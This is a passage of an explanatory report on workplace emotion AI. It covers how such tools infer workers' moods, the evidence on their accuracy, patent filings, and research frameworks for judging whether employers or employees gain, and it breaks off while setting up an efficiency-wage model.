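# Who benefits from workplace emotion AI: how gains are divided between employers and employees

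## What is workplace emotion AI, and who sees its results?

Workplace emotion AI is software marketed as able to infer a worker's emotion, mood or stress from data such as facial video, voice on phone calls, the wording of chat messages, pulse or typing rhythm. Call centres buy it to keep agents sounding friendly, haulage firms to catch drowsy drivers, and personnel departments to get early warning of burnout. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) report in *Emotion AI at Work* that vendors promise these buyers higher productivity, fewer safety and security risks, more loyal customers and a healthier workforce. The firm pays for the software and workers supply the data, so one may benefit without the other.

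Sentiment analysis is emotion AI applied to text such as emails, chat messages or call transcripts. Wellbeing analytics uses worker data, often including emotion AI results, to estimate stress, burnout or morale for a person or a team. In this report, the employer is the firm that buys the tool and keeps the profit from it. Managers count as employees, though they may read the results as well as appear in them.

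### One call, from voice to decision

MetLife, the US insurer, has for years used software that measures the energy, pace and tone of its call-centre agents' voices. If an agent sounds tired, a coffee cup pops up on their screen as a reminder to perk up, according to Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*.

A system that estimates emotion from a voice usually works in three steps. First, it cuts the audio into short stretches and measures physical properties of each one, such as pitch, loudness, speed and the length of pauses. It may also transcribe the words and analyse those. Second, a model turns the measurements into an estimate, such as a 70% probability that the speaker is annoyed or an energy score of two out of five. Developers train the model on recordings that people have labelled "angry" or "calm", adjusting it until its output matches the labels. Third,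 the system applies a rule that triggers an action if the score falls below a set level.

The same recording can produce different results for different recipients. The agent might see a coffee cup icon, while the supervisor might get a score for every call and a weekly ranking. The estimate might also go to the software that distributes calls. Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, a study of patent applications, describe a system that rates how well each agent handles angry callers and then sends more of them to the agents who do it best. That probably suits the firm and the callers, but it makes the day worse for the most skilled agents, in a job where angry customers already contribute to burnout. Another application proposes that employers use readings of tiredness, stress and "negative attitude to work" when they choose whom to promote and whom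 to lay off.

Agents managed their voices long before emotion AI. Sociologists call this emotional labour, which means managing one's own feelings, or the display of them, because the job requires it. An agent can change only the outward tone (surface acting) or try to actually feel cheerful (deep acting). Boyd and Andalibi argue that emotion AI adds to the load, because the agent now has to sound right to the caller and the supervisor and also score well on a model. When the model's scores for friendliness differ from people's judgments, the agent has extra work to do, and this work increases with the number of errors the model makes.

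### Where the idea came from, and why psychologists dispute it

Employers have been interested in workers' inner lives for about a century. Roemmich and colleagues trace this interest from interviews and attitude surveys in the 1920s, through personality tests in the 1960s, to the lie detectors that were widespread by the late 1970s. The computing side dates from the 1990s, when Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the name "affective computing" to the study of machines that recognise and respond to emotion. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026) collects the reasons that speech researchers give for their work. It includes an early call-centre example from 2000, a system that would detect from the customer's side when an automated call had gone badly enough to need a human operator. By 2019, another paper in the collection listed call-centre monitoring as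 a promising application.

Many of these systems assume that outward signs reveal inner states. For faces, the fullest examination of that assumption is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), which reviews studies of adults in many cultures, of infants and children, and of people born blind. The researchers asked whether people usually scowl when they are angry (reliability), whether they rarely scowl when they are not (specificity), whether the pattern holds across studies and populations (generalisability), and whether the person in the experiment was really angry (validity). For anger and the five other emotions they examined, they found that people make the expected face more often than chance would produce, but nowhere near consistently enough to diagnose the feeling from the face.

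Software can detect anger better than chance and still be wrong most of the times it reports it. Americans scowl in about 35% of the moments when they are angry, according to Barrett, whose figure appears in The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. Suppose, for illustration, that an office worker is angry 5% of the time and also scowls in 10% of the moments when not angry, because of concentration or screen glare. In 1,000 moments, the worker would scowl in about 18 of the 50 angry ones and 95 of the other 950. Software that reported anger at every scowl would be right about 16% of the time.

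The older argument that emotions can be read from faces rested partly on an easy test. Researchers showed a posed photograph and a short list of emotion words to people from many countries, who picked the expected word. When people chose their own words, they agreed less and gave several different answers for the same face.

Other psychologists are more hopeful. Alan Cowen and three colleagues replied in the same journal issue, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* summarises their argument. They think the problem is working with only six emotions and only the face. They argue that people express more than 20 emotions through face, voice and body together, in ways that vary with culture and situation, and that large statistical models could map them. If they are right, better tools are possible. But their argument doesn't support products that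 read six basic emotions from a webcam, because they reject that approach too.

### How accurate the tools are at work

*I Didn't Know I Looked Angry* (Kaur, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) tested a facial-analysis tool on 15 people at a technology company. The tool logged their expressions during a working day, 104 hours in all, while they noted in a diary every half hour how they felt. The emotion that the tool picked as dominant matched the diary 35.4% of the time. The match rose to 58.6% when the researchers looked for spikes away from each person's usual expression and added information about what the person was doing. One reason for the mismatch seems to be that people in front of a screen do not show much on their faces, while the pictures used in training show posed expressions. The study was small and lasted one day, and diaries also contain errors.

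In *WELD*, Sun (2025) analysed 30 months of data on 49 staff at a Chinese technology company, which ran ceiling cameras over an open-plan office as part of its own wellbeing programme. The software gave each face a probability for each of seven expressions, up to six times a minute. On a sample of 1,000 frames, it agreed with trained human raters 88.2% of the time, which is higher than the earlier figures. But the programme never asked the staff how they felt, so the 88.2% measures how well the software matches a trained observer looking at the same picture.

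Sun's other results should worry managers who would rely on such a chart. Across all frames, the software gave "angry" an average probability of 0.194, which Sun attributes to the software misreading neutral Asian faces, one of several racial biases in these tools. The only clear shift in the group's measured mood, in June 2023, came from a change of software version, but a manager looking at the graph would have seen it as a change in morale. Sun also tested whether expressions in a person's first 30 days could predict resignation. A simple model scored 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing, but the score fell to 0.52 once the analysis accounted for how long each person had been there. An early pilot reached 0.99 because it included data from the days just before people left. Vendors' claims to predict resignations need at least the same checks.

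The same gap between observers and the people observed appears outside offices. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a model described the emotions of people working with a robot. Its descriptions had a similarity of 0.860 to those of outside observers and, in a second experiment, 0.693 to the people's own reports. The people reported afterwards, so memory may account for some of the drop. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), a facial module matched users' own reports 23.8% of the time, against 16.7% for a random guess. It mostly detected disgust and anger in people who said they were happy or calm.

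Voice and text analysis have the same problem. The best model in *EmoNet-Voice* (2025) had a correlation of 0.42 with expert ratings of recorded speech, so its scores account for less than a fifth of the variation in those ratings. Results were much worse for quiet states such as concentration, which are common at work. Tests on real calls are scarce. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026), a study of patients' calls to automated clinical phone lines, found that earlier evaluations had relied on acted, synthetic or read speech, or on transcripts alone. It identified no earlier test of whether audio improves on the transcript for detecting frustration in spontaneous clinical calls. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) argues that detecting emotion in customer-service messages does little to stop an ongoing conversation from escalating.

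Typing and screen use reveal even less. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrustmeWatcher*, recorded the computer activity of 17 office workers over 10 to 28 working days each and tried to predict their answers to short questionnaires on topics such as mood, stress and engagement. On a scale from 0 to 6, the model's average squared error was 0.78. Guessing each person's usual score gave 0.85, so using application logs and keystrokes reduced the error by only about 8%.

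How much the inaccuracy of emotion AI matters depends on what the employer uses it for. A call centre needs its agents to sound friendly, so a tool that judges their voices as a listener would may be good enough for the firm, even if they are miserable. A tool for finding burnout has to be right about how the worker feels, and the evidence that these tools can do this is poor. The uses that would most directly help workers therefore need a kind of accuracy the tools lack.

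### Who receives the result

Some tools report only to the worker. In Yu and colleagues' design, the model runs on the worker's own computer, shows a daily estimate, and suggests how splitting time differently between tasks such as communication and writing would have changed the score. The worker can switch off the camera and eye tracker. *Exploring a Real-time Feedback Display of Non-Verbal Cues in Online Work Meetings* (2026) tested a live display that shows people their own smiles, nods, gaze and posture during video calls. The display was right about those visible cues 74% of the time and did not try to infer feelings. A wrong reading does little harm when only the worker sees it and can ignore it, and one participant who thought the display was not quite accurate still found it useful.

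MetLife's coffee cup prompt similarly appears on the agent's own screen, but the employer runs the system, and nothing in the prompt's design prevents the firm from also recording who receives it.

Other tools show managers results for named employees. *Employee listening* (Green, 2026) quotes Anna Tavis of New York University, who expects managers to go into check-ins with something like a dashboard of the whole team. With these tools, a wrong reading can influence a conversation about pay, and the worker may never learn that it did.

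Personnel departments often get team averages. Sentiment analysis of Slack messages and email can flag a drop in a team's tone, Green reports, but cannot show whether the workload, the manager or a reorganisation caused it. Keyia Burton, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, advises employers to pair the analysis with direct questions. Averages give workers some privacy, though less than it seems when the group is small. In Sun's data, three of the 49 people account for 52.2% of the records because they spent the most time at their desks, so a plain average over all the records would mostly reflect those three.

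Finally, the estimate can go to other software that acts on it, as in the routing of angry callers. Such software can also restrict a worker's access to a system or trigger a security check. According to Roemmich and colleagues, security uses tend to have a narrower audience, with an IT team holding the data under tighter controls. The selling point of automation here is speed, but no person gets a chance to question an odd reading before the software acts on it.

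These categories overlap. The Chinese company's programme was for wellbeing, but its notice to staff also allowed the data to be used for "internal management". Using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for is called function creep, and it can turn a private aid into a performance record without any change to the sensors.

### What 86 patent applications proposed

Companies seldom publish how they use emotion AI, so Boyd and Andalibi studied patent applications. In December 2020 they searched US applications for computing inventions whose abstracts mentioned emotion, mood or related terms, and found 1,163. Of these, 879 automated the detection of emotion, and 86 of those mentioned workers or job applicants, even as an example. The 86 applications date from 1998 to 2020, with a marked recent increase. IBM filed 16, more than any other applicant. The applications named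 customer service more often than any other industry.

Text was the most common input, used in about 40 applications, followed by speech (37), facial images (25) and body signals such as heart rate (about 25). Roughly 20 used posture and gesture, and 13 or 14 used keystrokes or similar computer behaviour. More than half combined several types. One application listed medical data, family information, purchases and criminal history as possible inputs, and others mention how the worker's favourite sports team is doing. Inventors have a reason to write such lists, because a broad claim keeps rivals out, but the permission they seek is also broad.

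Fifty-two applications claimed to detect "emotion", 15 "mood", 8 "sentiment", 7 "tone" and 4 "stress". Seventeen turned the result into a score. Several claimed to detect feelings that a person was trying to hide. Some reported only problems, such as anger or conflict, and none looked only for good work that a firm could reward. Forty-one did not describe their training data, so readers cannot judge whether their claims could hold.

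The proposed actions matter most for the question of who gains. One application could propose several.

| Proposed action | Applications (of 86) |
|---|---|
| Produce a chart or report | 36 |
| Make recommendations to the person monitored | 24 |
| Inform a performance evaluation | 19 |
| Judge availability for meetings, or manage tasks | 10 |
| Invoke security protocols | 8 |
| Try to change the person's mood | 7 |
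| Try to motivate the person | 6 |
| Prompt a supervisor to intervene | 6 |
| Evaluate or change a policy or programme | 5 |
| Show targeted advertisements | 5 |
| Change how workplace robots behave | 4 |
| Diagnose the person or refer them to a clinician | 3 |
| Inform the training of new workers | 2 |
| Contact the authorities | 2 |

Boyd and Andalibi found that 23 of the 86 patent applications proposed something that could directly affect a person's employment. About the same number offered recommendations to the person monitored, so inventors intended both to help workers and to judge them. Eight of the applications that fed performance evaluations relied on a single source of data, such as facial expressions or phone recordings.

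Patent applications are evidence of what inventors intended, but they cannot show that anyone built, sold or used the product as described. Firms may also use tools in ways no inventor wrote down. The search ended in 2020, before large language models made it cheap to analyse the tone of every message in a company. The counts give a fair picture of what inventors thought employers would pay for, but they are not a reliable way to estimate the share of today's tools that affect people's jobs.

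### How much employers use it in 2026

Nobody seems to have a good figure for how many employers use emotion AI. An industry estimate cited by Roemmich and colleagues had half of US employers using it to monitor mental wellbeing by 2024, and the evidence since then consists mostly of examples. InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026) cites a Gartner figure of about 60% of large companies, but that covers general monitoring software, which logs keystrokes and screens. A forecast cited in The Atlantic has the global market for emotion AI tripling to $9 billion by 2030, but sales are a poor guide to how many workers the tools cover. Few US states require employers to disclose electronic monitoring, so some workers won't know that emotion AI is being used on them.

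Workplace emotion AI is spreading from service jobs to office jobs. Burger King is piloting a headset assistant called Patty that rates staff for friendliness, according to The Decoder's summary of Ellen Cushing's feature for The Atlantic. Framery, a furniture maker, has tested office chairs with sensors for heart rate, breathing and nervousness. Slack users can add Aware, which scores staff chat for "sentiment and toxicity". MorphCast analyses faces in meetings, and moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area after the European Union barred most emotion AI at work. California has since moved towards its own ban (Santiago, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, 2026). Trucks already have cameras that look for fatigue in drivers' faces, and drivers have an obvious interest in these cameras working.

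Large technology firms are also filing patents. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) names Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta among the companies interested in data on how people feel at work. InternetUA says their patent applications cover voice, gesture and facial expression. The limits of Boyd and Andalibi's study also apply to these filings.

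Some new products use the software to monitor bosses. Dunham (2026), in *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*, describes tools from vendors such as Smarsh and Global Relay that use large language models to scan emails, chats and meeting transcripts for bullying and harassment. Demand seems likely, since six in ten of the more than 1,300 US workers in an April 2026 Harris Poll said they had a toxic boss. Christopher To of Rutgers University thinks the software has two advantages over human observers. It can follow a manager's messages across years and many subordinates, and it covers private exchanges that colleagues never witness. But it misses anything that happens in person, and it can mistake a joke between friends, or a fair reprimand, for abuse. Christopher To would use it to decide which cases a human should look at first.

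Detecting abusive messages from managers is the clearest case in which workers might gain from surveillance that their employer pays for. But to find these messages, the software also has to process subordinates' replies, so it monitors the victims too. It alerts the employer, which may want to protect the worker or to get early warning of a lawsuit.

### What each side can gain or lose

Weighing the benefits means considering four items for the employer and six for the worker. The call centre provides examples of most of them.

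| | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer** | | |
| Output | Friendlier or faster calls, more sales | Time wasted on false readings |
| Labour cost | Less supervision, fewer staff per call | Higher pay to attract people to a monitored job |
| Turnover | Early warning of people about to leave | Resignations over the monitoring |
| Legal risk | Early discovery of harassment | Claims over privacy or discrimination |
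| **Worker** | | |
| Pay | Bonuses, or a share of higher output | A missed rise after a bad score |
| Effort | Better-timed breaks, useful coaching | More emotional labour, more angry callers |
| Health | Someone notices fatigue or burnout | Stress from constant observation |
| Privacy | Control over one's own data, if only the worker sees them | Exposure of feelings the worker meant to keep private |
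| Discretion | Better information for choosing how to work | Prompts and scores in place of judgement |
| Job security | Evidence against an abusive manager | Dismissal on the strength of a score |

Managers can both gain and lose, because a dashboard may save them work but also flag their own emails. Customers and vendors are third parties. A caller may get a more patient agent, but usually has their own voice analysed too. The employer pays the vendor once the contract is signed, whether or not the software improves anyone's mood.

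## How have researchers framed the question of who gains?

People analytics uses data about employees to inform decisions on hiring, pay, promotion, staffing and management, and emotion AI is one of its newer data sources. Researchers have approached the question of who gains in at least five ways. Some treat workers' mood as an input to performance. Others test whether firms and workers gain together, catalogue the risks, study control over workers' effort, or start from justice for the people whose data the tools use. They disagree about some facts, but they also measure different things, so two groups can study the same tool and reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong.

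### Mood as an input to performance

Employers and vendors usually make a business case. Bevan (2021) writes in *The dopamine dividend*, a paper for the UK's Institute for Employment Studies, that employers increasingly see psychological wellbeing as "a factor of production", an input like machinery. A century ago, by contrast, Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", broke jobs into small tasks and attached a payment to each. Managers did not need to know how workers felt, because pay motivated the workers. Henry Ford thought that enjoyment belonged outside working hours.

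The modern argument for workplace emotion AI is that mood affects whether people take a job, turn up, work well and stay, and that software can spot a dip early enough for a manager to do something about it. Mood can change within hours, so a survey every two years misses most of the changes. Mantello and Ho (2023) are critics of the technology, but in *Emotional AI and the future of wellbeing in the post-pandemic workplace* they cite an estimate that stress, anxiety and other negative emotions cost the world economy over $1 trillion a year in lost productivity.

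In this argument, the gain that counts is the employer's, and it should appear in figures for attendance, output or turnover. Workers benefit incidentally, but the employer has no reason to help them when helping costs more than the alternative. Suppose software flags a call-centre agent as close to burnout. The employer can give the agent fewer calls, or wait for the agent to quit and hire someone else. Where recruitment is cheap, replacing the agent may be more profitable, and the early warning will have helped the firm plan for it. Bevan lists joining, attending, performing well and staying as results, but not pay.

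Bevan supports looking after employees' mental health, which he calls "enlightened self-interest", but has doubts about mood tracking. An app for tracking and managing one's own moods can imply that employees are responsible for fixing their unhappiness, while the workload causing it stays the same.

### Whether firms and workers gain together

Researchers in human resource management have argued for two decades about whether practices that help the firm also help its workers. They distinguish three possible results. Under mutual gains, firm performance and worker wellbeing both rise. Under conflicting outcomes, performance rises because workers bear more strain. Under mutual losses, strain rises and performance eventually falls as a result.

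Researchers who expect mutual gains mostly rely on social exchange theory. They argue that employees who are trained and rewarded well feel they owe the firm something and work harder. Those who expect conflicting outcomes rely on labour process theory. They argue that competition pushes managers to get more work out of each employee, and that training schemes and appraisals that look generous also intensify and monitor the work. Those who expect mutual losses agree that these practices strain employees, but think tired and anxious people eventually do worse work.

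In *Employee Well-being and the HRM–Organizational Performance Relationship* (2011), Van De Voorde, Paauwe and Van Veldhoven reviewed 36 quantitative studies from 1995 to 2010 to see whether the evidence better fitted mutual gains or conflicting outcomes. They divided wellbeing into happiness, health and relationships at work. Happiness and relationships rose with organizational performance, but health seemed to fall. Workers could therefore be both more satisfied and more exhausted, and a researcher who asked only about satisfaction would report that everyone had gained.

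Peccei and Van De Voorde (2019), in *Human resource management–well-being–performance research revisited*, reviewed 46 studies published in 13 leading journals between 2000 and 2018. About two thirds of the 134 results they coded fitted some form of mutual gains, 12% fitted conflicting outcomes or mutual losses, and the remaining 22% fitted none of the three.

These studies were unlikely to produce anything other than these results, which appear to support the optimists. Three quarters of the models that researchers set out to test were mutual-gains models, and most of the rest came from a single study. Only eight of the 46 studies measured health, such as stress or anxiety, so most could not have detected a rise in stress. Peccei and Van De Voorde suspect that more attention to health would give a more balanced set of results.

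The designs were weak too. Four in five studies took all their measurements at one time. Two in five did this and also relied on a single source, often employees who rated the firm's practices, their own wellbeing and performance. A cheerful person may rate all three highly, which produces a correlation even if the practices do nothing. Profitable firms may also be able to afford to treat their staff better, in which case performance improves wellbeing rather than the reverse. Almost none of the studies considered this possibility.

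Only 37% of the models the researchers proposed held up in their original form. This figure slightly understates their success, because one study alone tested 48 rival models that could not all be right. *High-performance work systems and individual performance* (Shi, Van Veldhoven and colleagues, 2024) has since used a better design for the question, following people over time and treating happiness and health separately.

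This research has more basic limits when applied to emotion AI. Peccei and Van De Voorde included only studies of whole systems of practices, so a study of one monitoring tool would not have qualified. "Mutual gains" also describes whether both sides gain, not how the gains are divided. If a tool earned a firm £1 million and made its agents very slightly happier, that would count as mutual gains. The classification would be the same if the firm gave half the money to the agents, because pay is not one of the outcomes.

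The most common measure of wellbeing, used in over half of the 46 studies, was workers' commitment to the organisation. This is an odd way to decide who gains, because a more committed workforce plainly benefits the employer but less obviously benefits the workers.

### The dangers of people analytics

*The dark sides of people analytics* (Giermindl, Strich and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 66 academic papers. Of these, 53 discussed the opportunities of people analytics and 10 examined or mentioned its risks, but only three of the 10 investigated the risks directly. This imbalance appeared even though the review excluded articles written for practitioners, which one would expect to be more enthusiastic. Rigorous tests of the benefits were rare, and much of the evidence was anecdotal.

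Giermindl and colleagues describe six dangers, which often harm the employer too. One is that managers trust a crude measure. Microsoft's MyAnalytics, for example, counts email traffic, response times and hours in meetings, which reflect only a small part of what an office worker contributes. A firm that relies on such figures may promote and dismiss the wrong people. Another danger is the self-fulfilling forecast. If a firm trains only the recruits it predicts will do well, they will probably outperform the others, and the firm will conclude that its forecasts were good.

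A model trained on past data can reproduce its biases. Amazon built a recruiting tool that looked for people like its successful hires of the previous ten years. Most of those hires were men, so the tool favoured men, and Amazon abandoned it.

Managers are a separate party from employers and employees. A manager who always follows the software gets less practice in judging people, and may be unable to explain to an employee why it recommended a dismissal. Giermindl and colleagues expect these problems to grow as software moves from describing the past to forecasting, recommending decisions, and finally making them. At each stage, fewer people can notice a mistake.

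They also explain that data about employees differ from data about customers because a customer can stop using an app, but an employee who depends on the wage can rarely refuse data collection.

Giermindl and colleagues drew these possible harms from theory and individual cases, and they do not estimate how often the harms occur or how much damage they do. Their search covered papers up to October 2020, before large language models became widespread.

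Gal, Jensen and Stein (2020), in *Breaking the vicious cycle of algorithmic management*, argue that people analytics hinders workers from developing their character and judgement, which virtue ethics treats as essential to a good life. A satisfaction survey would probably miss this loss. Workers cannot see how the system reaches its results (opacity), and it turns their conduct into numbers (datafication) and steers them with prompts (nudging). For example, an agent who waits for a nudge such as MetLife's coffee cup icon gets less practice in noticing when their own voice sounds tired. Good coaching could build that skill instead, and virtue is hard to measure in a call centre, so the objection is difficult to test.

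Loi's *People Analytics must benefit the people* turns the ethical concern into recommendations for employers that use automated systems to manage staff. A tool that helped only the firm would not meet the standard stated in the title.

### Control over effort and feeling

Sociologists of work start from conflict between employer and worker. Arlie Hochschild introduced the term emotional labour in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a book about how service firms turn their employees' feelings into a commercial product. If customers pay partly for friendliness, the employer has a reason to supervise it.

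Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin (2020) studied how employers use algorithms to control work. They list six methods: restricting, recommending, recording, rating, replacing and rewarding. A sentiment score can serve several of these at once, since employers can use it to rate an agent, justify a bonus and support a decision to replace the agent. Kellogg and colleagues also describe how workers resist. With emotion AI, resistance can look like obedience. Roemmich and colleagues point out that workers may put on more of a performance to keep their real feelings private. The legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa adds that US law does little to limit such monitoring.

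Mantello and Ho call emotion AI a new kind of "digital Taylorism". Taylor timed workers' movements, and they argue that employers now do something similar with moods. In their view, the aim is to extract more surplus value from workers' feelings. Surplus value is Marx's term for what workers produce beyond the worth of their wages. They also argue that workers whose feelings are always visible have no backstage where they can drop the act, and that shyness or sadness can become a liability at work.

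Mantello and Ho also write that no empirical evidence supports the belief that monitoring workers' moods raises productivity, which makes it hard to see where the extra surplus in this argument comes from. The employer might still profit by cutting supervisors or dismissing people more easily, but their paper has no data on either. If neither happens, the employer pays a vendor for nothing while workers lose privacy, and mutual losses would be a better description than exploitation. Employers might keep buying anyway. According to Social Europe's *Capitalism’s mirror stage*, they see quantifying workers' data as necessary to stay competitive.

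Research on control shows more clearly that some workers can gain while others lose. Giermindl and colleagues describe software from Percolata, a Silicon Valley company, that combined sensor data on movement in shops with sales figures. It ranked staff by sales per customer and drew up schedules in 15-minute slots, and the manager only had to press a button to send the schedule to everyone's phone. The shop hoped for higher sales, while staff with high scores got more hours, which left fewer for those with low scores.

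### Justice, and who owns the data

Researchers in human-computer interaction often start from the worker's perspective. Nazanin Andalibi's group at the University of Michigan uses relational ethics, which centres the needs of the people most affected by a technology. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues apply this approach to emotion AI in *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*. They call workers "data subjects" because the tools depend on their data and the results affect them.

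Corvite and colleagues asked workers partly because people who live with a system can recognise harms that others miss. They surveyed US adults, with extra recruitment of people of colour, transgender and non-binary people, and people with experience of mental illness. *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?* (2023) covers a wider range of stakeholders, with interviews of workers, people who run organisations, and people who build the tools.

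This research considers outcomes such as privacy, discrimination, stress and whether workers have any say, as well as differences between workers. Boyd and Andalibi point out that jobs traditionally seen as women's work tend to demand more emotional labour, which employers undervalue. If a tool enforces emotional labour more strictly, the extra work falls on people already underpaid for it.

Boyd and Andalibi also connect emotion AI to "data colonialism", by which they mean powerful institutions, such as governments and employers, creating data about citizens and workers and then claiming to own it. On this view, workers lose something as soon as the firm takes possession of a record of their feelings, even if nobody ever uses it.

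The comparison with colonialism is limited because colonial powers deprived people of their land, while agents still have their feelings after a firm analyses their calls. Workers also sign contracts and receive wages. A supporter of the comparison could reply with Giermindl and colleagues' point that people who depend on a wage can rarely refuse.

Mantello and Ho worry about ownership for a more practical reason, function creep. A firm could use an archive of emotional data to work out which age groups or nationalities seem most compliant and recruit accordingly. This would harm future applicants, who never took part in the programme. Mantello and Ho want workers to have access to their data and some control over it.

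*Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Andalibi, *Interactions*, 2025) contrasts vendors' promises of better performance and wellbeing with workers' expectations of anxiety, distraction and more emotional labour. But workers' expectations about hypothetical tools are weaker evidence than measurements of real tools' effects, and this research includes little about what employers earn from the tools. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a firm could afford to compensate its workers for what they lose.

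### One sentiment score, five verdicts

An invented case helps show the differences. Suppose a call centre transcribes every call and runs sentiment analysis on the text. Each agent gets a daily score from 0 to 100 for positive wording, and supervisors coach the agents with the lowest scores. After six months, customer ratings and profit are up. Slightly more agents like their job, but more also report exhaustion. Pay has not changed. The transcription software makes more mistakes with some regional accents, so agents with those accents get lower scores. The firm keeps all the scores on file.

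| Approach | Verdict on the call centre | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Business case | The tool works, because ratings and profit rose | Proof that ratings would have risen anyway, or a wave of resignations |
| Mutual gains research | Mutual gains on satisfaction, conflicting outcomes on exhaustion | A longer study of exhaustion and performance |
| Critical reviews | The firm may be coaching the wrong people | A check of the scores against other evidence of good work |
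| Control | The firm gets more emotional labour for the same wage | Higher pay, or a say for agents in how supervisors use the scores |
| Justice | Agents lost privacy, and those with certain accents lost most | Equal accuracy for all accents, and real freedom to refuse |

Some of these conclusions are compatible. A supporter of the business case and a sociologist of control could agree that the firm earns more while agents try harder for the same wage, though the first would call this productivity and the second exploitation. The results on satisfaction and exhaustion can also both be true, since they describe different parts of an agent's life.

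Other disagreements are factual, and better evidence could settle them. For example, an agent who handles cancellations all day has fewer chances to use positive words than one who takes new orders. If the score mostly reflects which calls an agent receives, the coaching doesn't help and the higher ratings have another cause. Researchers could test this by comparing agents who take the same kinds of calls.

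Six months of data may be too little to tell whether the right description is conflicting outcomes, in which the firm can go on profiting from exhausted agents, or mutual losses, in which the exhaustion eventually pulls the ratings down.

Critics' objections depend to different degrees on how accurate the tools are. Better software would weaken Giermindl and colleagues' complaints about crude measurement. Corvite and colleagues argue that important harms would remain even if the tools were accurate and unbiased. If the concern is control, accuracy could make things worse, because agents could no longer get away with faking cheerfulness.

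Suppose the firm gave agents half of the extra profit. Someone worried about unpaid effort should be much happier. The mutual-gains verdict would stay the same unless the money also changed how agents felt. People who object to a firm owning a record of its workers' feelings would still object, and no study of the call centre can settle that disagreement, which is about values.

Customers hardly appear in any of the five approaches except as a source of ratings, although call-centre products such as CallFinder, which Andalibi describes, analyse customers' emotions too.

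### The reply from defenders

Defenders of people analytics can compare it with a supervisor who judges call-center agents from a few calls and a general impression. An agent who takes 40 calls a day handles about 800 a month, so a supervisor who listens to four of them has heard 0.5%. Software scores all 800 by the same rule. Supporters in the papers that Giermindl and colleagues reviewed argue that this makes decisions fairer and more transparent, because intuition often comes from biased beliefs.

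Mantello and Ho report that in Asian countries where bias against women at work is common, women largely favour automated management because they hope it will judge their performance more objectively. This preference is better evidence about their current managers than about the quality of the software, but research that assumes workers oppose monitoring would miss it.

Monitoring can also reveal problems with management. If sentiment drops across a whole team soon after a new manager arrives, the manager is a more likely cause than separate bad moods. If it drops every Monday, when the queue is longest, the centre may need more staff on Mondays. Vendors already sell tools that look for harassment and bullying, such as a chatbot from the US company Spot that is meant to identify patterns of harassment.

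These are good arguments, but they depend on who sees the results and whether the employer acts on them. Scores that only the manager sees will not expose the manager's own failings. Coaching a few agents costs much less than hiring more people for Mondays, so the firm has a reason to treat the Monday dip as a problem with the agents' attitude. The benefits that defenders describe are most likely where someone other than the manager can see the team's results and press for a remedy.

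Using one model across many teams can reduce bias or make it worse. A prejudiced supervisor affects one team, while a model that misreads an accent does so on every call in every team. But a model can be easier to test than a supervisor's gut feeling. For example, people were able to find and document that Amazon's recruiting tool favored men. Testing requires access, though, and Mantello and Ho note that many vendors keep their designs secret. Anyone who defends emotion AI as fairer should therefore also want outsiders to be able to check the software.

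### Profit, pay and welfare in one study

Showing who gains would ideally require data on how one deployment affected the employer's profit, the workers' pay and the workers' wellbeing. None of the works in this section reports all three for an emotion AI tool. Peccei and Van De Voorde collected studies that measured both wellbeing and performance, sometimes including financial results, but they did not code pay. Corvite and colleagues report workers' opinions but no company financial data. A study covering all three may exist elsewhere, but the basic evidence still seems thin. In 2025, Andalibi still described the profit from emotion AI as "promised (though unproven)".

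A study of who gains would not be hard to design. A call centre could introduce an emotion score in some teams a few months before others, choosing the order at random. Researchers would then compare profit per agent, hourly pay including bonuses, exhaustion and job satisfaction between the two groups. They would also need to follow the agents who quit, because if the most exhausted people leave, the average wellbeing of those who remain can rise even though nobody is better off.

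Data on who gains are hard to get. Employers hold the figures for profit and pay, and have little reason to publish results that might support a pay claim. Workers may not answer honestly about exhaustion if they think their employer will see their answers. Researchers therefore have to combine studies of sales, pay and stress from different firms, and often of different tools. A gain for employers in one study may be unrelated to a loss for workers in another.

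## Does economic theory expect workers to share the gains?

Without a study that tracks profit, pay and wellbeing together, the next best guide is economic theory, which has covered workplace monitoring for more than 40 years. It mostly predicts that employers will keep the gains unless workers have other good jobs to go to. Employers often pay extra when they can't see how hard people work, and better monitoring removes the need for that extra pay.

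### Why employers pay more than they have to

In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) asked why employers don't cut wages and hire the many unemployed people who would work for less than the going wage.

Their answer is that employers cannot watch effort perfectly. If dismissed workers could immediately get an identical job elsewhere, dismissal would not be a punishment, and everyone would slack off. So each firm pays a bit more than its rivals to make its jobs worth keeping. When all firms do this, wages rise, firms hire fewer people, and some workers end up unemployed. The risk of unemployment then keeps the others working hard.

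Economists call this kind of pay an efficiency wage. It is more than the firm needs to pay to fill the job, and the difference is part of the worker's rent, meaning whatever the job gives them beyond the least they would accept to take it. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's explanation, identical workers can earn different wages because firms that find it hard to check on their staff pay more.

Emotion AI makes checking easier. An employer that can hear every call has less reason to pay agents enough to fear losing the job.

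### Working out the wage

Suppose the effort is emotional labour. A call-centre agent can stay patient and friendly for the whole shift or make little effort. The model uses six quantities, with money in thousands of dollars a year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Pay | To be found |
| z | Value of being unemployed, including benefits, free time and the chance of another job | 20 |
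| e | Cost of the effort to the agent | 10 |
| r | Discount rate, or how much less the agent values money a year later | 0.05 |
| b | Rate at which jobs end for ordinary reasons, such as moving house | 0.15 |
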